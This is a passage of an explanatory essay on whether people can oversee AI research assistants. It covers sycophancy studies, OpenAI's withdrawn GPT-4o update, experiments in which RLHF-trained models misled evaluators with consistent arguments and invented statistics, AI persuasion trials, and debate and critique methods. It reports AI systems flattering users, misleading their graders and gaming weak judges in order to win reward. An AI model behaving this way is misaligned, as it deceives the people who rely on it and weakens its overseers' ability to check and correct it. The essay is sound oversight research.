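Suppose an assistant writes 100 research reports. The evaluator accepts 90% of the correct ones, 10% of those with obvious errors and 80% of those with subtle errors.

| | Written | Accepted |
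| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct reports | 60 | 54 |
| Reports with obvious errors | 30 | 3 |
| Reports with subtle errors | 10 | 8 |
| Subtle errors as a share of all errors | 25% | 73% |

Her judgement is useful, since 83% of the reports she accepts are correct, compared with 60% of all the reports the assistant wrote. But most of the mistakes in the reports she accepts are now of the kind she can't detect.

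Training repeats this selection many times. As a crude model, suppose each round changes how common each type of report is in proportion to how often the evaluator accepts it. After three rounds, obvious errors have almost disappeared, but subtle errors still make up about 10% of reports, as they did at the start. Her acceptance rate has risen from 65% to 89%. The assistant makes fewer errors than before, but nearly all that remain are ones she usually misses.

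Subtle errors slowly decline in this model because the evaluator accepts correct reports slightly more often than subtly wrong ones. If the subtly wrong reports are more pleasing to read and she accepts 95% of them, they make up 22% of all reports after ten rounds and 71% after fifty, and her acceptance rate rises throughout.

An evaluator who misses many errors can still train a good assistant, as long as she accepts correct work more often than each kind of wrong work. She can end up accepting wrong reports more often than correct ones if the wrong ones agree with her or are more convincing. Clymer's third premise is that the grading doesn't reward agreement or persuasiveness.

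### Agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that sycophancy was common in five assistants released by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They took the term from earlier work by Ajeya Cotra and by Ethan Perez and others.

In one test, the assistants commented more favourably on mathematics solutions, arguments and poems when the user said she liked them, and less favourably when she said she disliked them. In another, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, one model's accuracy fell by as much as 27%. These models are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

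The study's explanation has held up better. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences that Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then fitted a model that used these features to predict which answer the person had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. However, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

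Human ratings were probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Some forms of it increased when Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage. Sharma and colleagues think earlier stages of training probably contributed.

It is hard to measure how much raters reward sycophancy, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate justified from unjustified agreement by using a language model to judge whether each user's claim was sound and how far each answer endorsed it. The model's verdicts on whether an answer was sycophantic matched the human majority's in 92% of 299 test cases. They then applied the model to three sets of human preferences: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, which collects public votes on pairs of chatbot answers;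 and Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | 10.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Factual and valid | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
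| Factual, with evidence or experts on both sides | 9.8 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, and invalid | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. In their view, this weakens the simple explanation that models flatter users because raters like flattery. They also point out that ratings could lead to flattery indirectly. If most users' claims are valid, raters will reward agreement for good reasons, but the model may still learn that agreement in general earns reward.

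The third row is the closest to research, where the question is open and the evidence is divided. In two of the three datasets, people leaned towards the answer that endorsed the user's view. This preference is stronger than it looks, because many of the comparisons were ties. Excluding ties, people in HH-RLHF chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, which is a score difference of about 0.35 under the Bradley–Terry rule. That is nearly as large as the 0.4 in the earlier example, where raters were swayed by better writing. But part of the difference may be deserved, because the more agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways.

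When a language model replaces the human evaluator, the wording of its instructions also matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small Llama model using judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed those values. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasised the values than when they suppressed them. Emphasising randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others. A developer who asks an AI judge to reward supportive answers may therefore get somewhat more sycophancy, but the effect was modest even for values chosen to produce it.

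Information about the user had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A previous conversation also raised it, even one with a different user, while long, impersonal analytical text slightly lowered it. The questions covered factual, moral and personal matters and were written to tempt a model into agreeing, so the seven-point increase is not an estimate of how often a research assistant would change a conclusion to please someone.

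Still, the result suggests an easy precaution. The water manager can ask her question in a fresh session, without saying who she is or that she hopes the lining is safe. Leaving out her hopes may also protect the assistant's reasoning from the latent sycophancy described earlier, in which a model raises fewer objections after the user reveals an opinion. She should still mention that her water is acidic, because that is relevant to whether the lining is safe.

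### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

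OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the new signal probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This early assessment did not include figures for how much each change contributed.

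The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard test questions before release, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test and trial results and released the update.

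The trial could not have served as an independent check because it measured whether users liked the model, and the new signal had trained the model to be liked. An update that made answers more pleasing but less sound would have passed. The expert testers had better evidence than the trial provided, but they could not quantify it.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, decided by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. It promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to let volunteers try models early, and to hold back a model if testers' impressions are bad, even when the measurements look good. It did not report how well these changes work.

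The company noticed within days because effusive praise is easy to see. A research assistant that slanted its findings slightly towards what its users hoped would be much harder to catch. The manager would see one well-argued report that the lining is safe, and she would have no reason to compare it with the report that a more pessimistic manager received.

### Graders with no opinion

Clymer proposes training on questions on which graders have no fixed view, so that an assistant gains nothing by guessing their opinions. But the grader in his minimum-wage example feels that government should stay small, so she will still find some arguments more natural than others. She is unlikely to correct for this leaning because she doesn't think of herself as having an opinion.

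This does more damage when the graders lean the same way. Suppose half of them choose the small-government answer 60% of the time and the other half choose it 40% of the time. Overall, each answer wins half its comparisons, and the reward model learns no preference. If 80% of the graders lean towards small government, that answer wins 56% of the time and the reward model scores it about 0.24 higher. A developer can therefore reduce political bias by recruiting graders with different politics, even on questions where the graders have opinions. That doesn't help with leanings that nearly everyone shares, such as a taste for confident prose.

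Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend drawing raters from more representative groups. Community Alignment, a dataset that did this, showed almost no overall preference for agreement. However, it also differed from the other datasets in its questions, answers and instructions to raters, so the mix of raters may not be the reason.

One experiment by Sharma and colleagues comes close to testing graders who have nothing at stake. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each, they prepared a truthful answer that explained the mistake and a sycophantic answer that convincingly agreed with the user. Five crowdworkers then chose between the two answers without internet access. None of them was the user who held the misconception, so the sycophantic answer did not flatter the person judging it.

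The crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The experiment isn't a clean test of Clymer's remedy, because many of the misconceptions are widespread and some of the crowdworkers may have shared them. The sycophantic answers were also unusually polished, since the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and used a reward model to pick the best. Still, the experiment suggests that a well-argued answer written to please one person can also persuade a bystander.

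The reward model behind Claude 2 also sometimes scored sycophantic answers higher than truthful ones. On the hardest misconceptions, it did so 45% of the time, even when the truthful answer explained the user's mistake. When the truthful answer gave no explanation, the sycophantic answer scored higher for 95% of all the misconceptions. An honest assistant would therefore have received a much higher reward if it explained why the user was wrong.

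Sharma and colleagues also tested how much a better judge would help. They told a model to be sycophantic, had it generate 4,096 answers to each misconception, and had different judges choose the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth still chose one about 25% of the time, presumably because there was sometimes no truthful answer to choose. Showing the reward model a conversation in which the user had first asked for truthful answers made its choices somewhat less sycophantic.

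Neutral questions also give an assistant no practice in contradicting anyone. An assistant that is already sycophantic, as Claude 2 was, could go unpenalized on questions where the graders have no views, and still agree with a manager who hopes the lining is safe. To train the habit out, a developer would need some questions on which the user states a wrong opinion and agreeing with it reduces the reward. The developer has to know that the opinion is wrong, so these would mostly be questions with an answer key.

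### Learning to convince

An assistant has to guess an evaluator's opinion to agree with it, but it can persuade an evaluator who has no opinion. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing, even when nobody intends it.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. They first taught small models to imitate good examples, then trained them further with rewards that stood in for human approval. For the reading task, they used one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they noticed that people mostly judged a program by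 running a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest.

They then showed evaluators the models' answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after this training. Thirty-five of the evaluators were experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 were students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

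| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

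The models' correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators choosing between two options were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random. The evaluators kept up their effort. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

Evaluators' explanations for their verdicts help show how the models misled them. Before the training, a reading model might argue for one answer and then for the other, which revealed that its reasoning was unreliable. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence looked more authoritative. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate parts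 and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier version had passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect the problem. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified the bad programs of a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but this one did little better than guessing on the models in the study. Rewarding true correctness, which is only possible with an answer key, made the models more accurate, and their remaining mistakes fooled people far less often.

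The study's results are in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and concluded that major bugs may be responsible for a significant portion of the findings. They say the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not question the general idea that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

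They object to how the models became misleading. Even if they are right, experienced people who were paid to be accurate still accepted many wrong answers once those answers were consistent and well presented. But it is now unclear whether ordinary training on approval produces such answers, and how often. The programming experiment was weak evidence on this anyway, because a model that needs to pass only two easy tests has an obvious shortcut. The table's figures are therefore better read as evidence of what can happen than as an estimate of what usually happens.

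### What makes an AI system persuasive

Larger experiments have tested persuasion directly, although on politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a given position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. They also used a language model to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims made by the persuading models, and checked its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers.

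The models were most persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence. This moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to a person's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

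Most of the models' claims (81%) were accurate, but changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When told to provide facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI had changed the model's training between the two versions but is not publicly known to have changed its size.

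One part of the study closely resembles training on approval. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind, then generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one the model scored highest. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had asked for false claims. The replies that scored well also contained more claims.

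Making claims false doesn't seem to make them more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of under six claims, 16% of them inaccurate. They therefore made between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one, but also more than three times as many true ones.

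### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI systems and skilled people. Participants had a text conversation about a political issue without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

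| Human persuaders | How far they moved people (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. They improved slightly, but the AI was still 4.1 points ahead. In a separate experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

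The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Because the limit also made the replies shorter and slower, this result alone doesn't show that the number of claims was responsible. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

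Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. In process grading, a grader may easily mistake that feeling for a sign of good research.

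Knowing more about the issue reduced the AI's lead over human persuaders only a little, from 7.0 points among participants with relatively little knowledge of it to 5.4 points among those with relatively more.

Most of the persuasive effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. In the 2025 study, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. This fading does little to help an evaluator who has to decide within days.

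### From politics to research

Changing someone's political opinion is different from getting her to accept a false research finding. Most political positions can't be scored as right or wrong, so a shift of ten points isn't necessarily a mistake, and a participant who learned several true facts about housing policy might have been right to change her mind. The participants also had no reason to be careful, because they were taking a paid survey and nothing they cared about depended on the result. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The water manager, by contrast, can spend a day checking the references and ask a colleague.

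The models were also instructed to argue for one side, whereas people ask a research assistant to find out which side is right. An assistant trained on approval may still learn to advocate for whatever conclusion it reaches, because it gets more reward if the evaluator accepts that conclusion. Unlike the political experiments, those by Wen and colleagues test whether this happens, using evaluators whose job was to judge correctness. But their results are disputed, so the best evidence on persuasion comes from the less relevant political task.

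The finding about volume seems the most likely to carry over. A forty-page report contains far more claims than a fourteen-minute conversation, and its reader is less able to judge many of them. If more claims make people feel better informed whether or not the claims are true, the manager should give little weight to how thorough the report feels. She could ask for one page with the few claims the conclusion depends on, each with a source. The experiment with human-length replies suggests that she would then be harder to sway, although a short report may also leave out a qualification she needs.

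She can also check claims instead of counting them. If 30% of a report's claims are false and she checks ten at random, the chance that all ten are true is only about 3%. If 5% are false, the chance is about 60%. She should choose the claims at random because the ones the assistant puts forward may be the best supported. This works only for claims she can check, such as that a cited study reports a given figure.

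Using such checks as a training reward would restart the selection. The assistant would improve by making fewer false claims about citations and figures. But the remaining errors would increasingly concern matters she cannot check, such as the choice of solvent, and her ten random checks would find no errors.

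## Does help from other AI systems let non-experts judge better?

The water manager cannot tell that four of the assistant's studies used the wrong solvent, but a second AI system might detect this. It could list the flaws in the report, argue the opposite case, or break the conclusion into claims small enough for her to check. She can't judge the second system's chemistry either, so its help might not leave her better informed. Researchers test this by giving people such help on questions where someone else already knows the answer.

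### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without consulting experts or anything experts have written, and experts grade the results at the end. The non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a system that outperformed all human experts, except that experts can still check their answers.

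Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). To simplify the design, they used multiple-choice questions, so that an answer key could replace the experts, and let participants chat with the model but not retrain it. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little time to read the story, but the model had the full text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

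| | MMLU | QuALITY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People chatting with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People who chatted with the model did better than people or the model did alone. But the experiment was small, with five people per task, and Bowman and colleagues excluded the strongest person in each group because that person had outperformed the model unaided. Participants also became overconfident. On MMLU, access to the model raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%. When their combined vote reached the highest confidence the scale allowed (99%), it was right 81% of the time.

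Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and suggest a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU result, which is that participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a correct answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. They did best on questions where they sent the model no messages.

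This could explain almost all of the gain. MMLU questions have four options, so someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%, as the participants did alone. If she copies the model instead of guessing, and it gets 57% of those questions right, she will score about 76% without catching any of its mistakes. That is close to the score Bowman and colleagues observed. If the model already knew everything she knew, she would score no higher than the model does alone.

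The message counts are weak evidence by themselves, because people may talk longer about harder questions. The explanation also doesn't fit QuALITY, where nobody had read the story and the length of the conversation made no difference. On that task, participants often asked the model for a quotation and searched the story for it, a check that needs no expertise.

### Checking a model that is usually right

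Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, using two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. A longer version of the paper, published under the same title (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), gives the details of the first experiment. The researchers gave 192 people four questions each, chosen so that GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of the four correctly. People were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. If they had copied its original answers, they would have scored 75%.

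Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both options. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, those who read the arguments did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

People in the two groups gave 72 correct answers on questions where the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these cases, the person had got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the model had given the right answer during the chat, so the person did not have to spot an error. Looking for contradictions is a sensible tactic for a non-expert, but it will not work when the model's wrong answers are consistent with each other.

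In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the freelancers also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could investigate to check its answer. Those who received this help were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so neither group did better than it would have by copying GPT-4's answers.

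Experts thought only 39% of the questions suggested alongside GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding nothing can justify more confidence. Suppose the manager is 75% confident in an answer, and her search would turn up a contradiction 20% of the time if the answer is wrong and never if it is right. If she finds nothing, her confidence should rise to 79%. If she finds a contradiction, it should fall to zero, so her confidence in wrong answers should fall to 63% on average. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that they gave too much weight to finding nothing. Offering later participants $15 for each correct answer did not prevent the rise. However,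 GPT-4 was wrong on only twelve of the questions, and for some of those the material online may have supported its answer.

Another ten people, who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers, also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers lowered anyone's score. But Bowman and colleagues cite another experiment in which people and AI systems worked together less effectively when the system gave its answer before the person had tried the problem. The manager could therefore do some searching herself before she reads the assistant's conclusion.

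These experiments used older models and very simple kinds of help, and Recchia and colleagues do not think they count against stronger methods. But the experiments provide a useful test for such methods, which is whether people end up more accurate than they would by copying the model.

### Critique

A critic is a model that reads a piece of work and points out flaws, so the evaluator only has to check those flaws rather than find them herself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that in earlier studies, critiques written by models helped people notice mistakes in summaries and computer code, although the critics sometimes invented mistakes. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise.

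Elasky and colleagues used weaker models instead of people as judges. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution. A second copy of that model agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. The judge saw the problem, the solution and both arguments, then decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge sometimes saw an argument from only the first model, an arrangement called consultancy.

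Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairings of strong model and judge, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This improvement is valuable for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards whatever produced it.

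In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The judge also did far less of its own checking when a critic was present, and it took the critic's objections as testimony and summarised them. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic must be better than the judge at spotting errors, and that the judge must verify what the critic says. This rule is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it.

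The manager would easily meet the first condition, since almost any capable model is better at polymer chemistry than she is. The second is harder to meet. If a critic's objection is that four studies used the wrong solvent, she can open them and see which solvent they used, but not whether it was the wrong one. She could ask the critic for a source, such as a testing standard that names the right solvent, and then check some of the objection herself.

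A single critique may be enough. The judges did just as well when Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds, in which the two models answered each other.

Most of these studies measure only whether the judge reaches the right verdict. In *FindTheFlaws* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out that a judge can reject flawed work without finding the actual flaw. They assembled five datasets in which experts had marked whether each solution was correct. Most of the datasets also record what was wrong with the flawed solutions. One part of the collection contains arguments that give the right verdict on a computer program but misidentify its errors. This matters in training because if the manager marks a report down for an invented flaw, the assistant learns to avoid that flaw and keeps the real one.

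### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides which is right. In training, the winner gets the reward. The proposal rests on the hope that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei supported this with a theorem. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises it as showing that perfectly played debates let a judge with limited time answer any question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if doing so takes an enormous amount of time.

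For example, suppose a conclusion depends on a chain of 1,024 calculations, and the judge has time to check only one. The first debater states what the result should be at the halfway point. The second debater says which half contains the error, and they repeat the process on that half. After ten rounds, one calculation is left for the judge to check. If the conclusion is wrong and the second debater knows where the error is, the judge will find it.

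The experiments have been much less formal. In the most encouraging ones, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) both tested human judges, using QuALITY stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Michael's team got this result with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. Khan's team got it with language models, and the judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. When a lone consultant was more persuasive, the judges became less accurate, which Recchia and colleagues explain by noting that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants.

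The advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the story too. Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the benefit came from debaters finding the relevant passages rather than from better checking of arguments. A judge shown a quotation that contradicts one side needs no special skill to see who is right. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether debate helps people judge difficult reasoning.

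However, some of the manager's problems are of the easier kind. Her report claims that no published study has found leaching from this lining in acidic water, and she could not check that without repeating the whole search. A second system, rewarded for proving the first one wrong, would do the search for her. If it found such a study, she could open it and read the result. Judging whether six months of data support a claim about twenty years is harder, because she already has the data but doesn't know how to interpret them.

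Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on this harder kind of problem, including mathematics, coding and logic. Their judges were weaker language models that could see the whole problem. Debate did not consistently do better than having the judge answer the question directly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

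Kenton's team also tried open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it chooses. This is closer to how people use a research assistant, and it is harder for debate to outperform because the judge can do well by agreeing with the consultant. Judges were not consistently more accurate overall with debate, but they did better with it when the model being judged was wrong. This matches what Recchia and colleagues found when they showed people arguments for both options.

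### What 2026 added

Carro and colleagues used human judges. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for the opposing statements. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. In all, 507 people took part, divided among several versions of the experiment. Carro and colleagues also had a range of weaker models judge the debates. The table shows how often some of the judges chose the true statement.

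| Judge | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after a single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not quite statistically significant, but the other changes after a debate were. The improvement for people is encouraging, though random guessing could account for about half of it. Judges who ignored the debate and guessed again at random would have risen from 41% to 50% on average.

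More confident people tended to be more accurate. Among everyone who had read a debate, 61% chose correctly, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident. Combining several people's answers in a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not raise accuracy further. Among model judges, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels that mixed several models from 58% to 64%, but it did not help panels made up of copies of one model, which are more likely to make the same errors.

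Carro and colleagues think debate may help most when it gives the judge new information. The model judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they had less to learn. The human judges hadn't, and they learned the facts from the debaters. If so, the gain in this experiment also came from giving judges information they lacked. The questions were about facts and did not require many steps of reasoning, and no domain experts had checked the statements.

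The best evidence on reasoning comes from a training experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one of Google's Gemini models on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge's verdict was its reward. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution. The judge voted eight times, and the solver and critic were each rewarded with the share of votes they won.

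In the ordinary version, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher than without the critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, and they are right to, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

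Debate helped in this case even though the judge could see the whole problem and solution. But it worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited how much the critic could write. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer arguments and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length, as people did in the persuasion experiments. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. They cite another 2026 study, by Wells and others, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

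Both training studies used models as judges. Human judges have different weaknesses, so a word limit that protects a model may not protect people.

### Splitting a question into parts

Decomposition means splitting a question into smaller ones until a person can check each one. The claim that the lining is safe for twenty years might depend on how fast a compound leaches in the laboratory, how acidity changes that rate, how much water passes through the pipe, and what concentration the law allows. The manager can look up the last two herself. An assistant could split the first two further, for example into what a particular study measured and whether its samples resembled the utility's pipes.

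Bowman and colleagues describe a more ambitious family of methods, in which people grade a model with help from a critique assistant they trained in the same way. In principle, each round of training lets people supervise slightly harder work than the last.

Small errors accumulate when an argument has many parts. If a conclusion depends on 20 claims and the manager judges each one correctly 98% of the time, she has a 67% chance of getting all of them right. She also has to trust how the assistant split the question. If the assistant never mentions that linings become brittle with age, she can check every part correctly and still approve a lining that fails.

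The studies discussed here provide little experimental evidence on decomposition. Recchia and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet break long answers into single facts, used web searches to classify each fact as supported or not, and had Claude combine the results into a verdict. This was no more accurate than asking a model the question directly. No human evaluator took part, so the result doesn't show how well people would do with the same list of facts.

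### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In the debate about 1,024 calculations, the second debater had to know which half contained the error. Suppose instead that an assistant argues in 1,024 steps that the lining is safe. Every step looks sound, but one is wrong, and neither side knows which. The second debater has good reason to think the conclusion is false, but can only guess which half to challenge. After ten guesses, its chance of reaching the faulty step is 1 in 1,024. The judge will almost certainly inspect a sound step and rule that the lining is safe.

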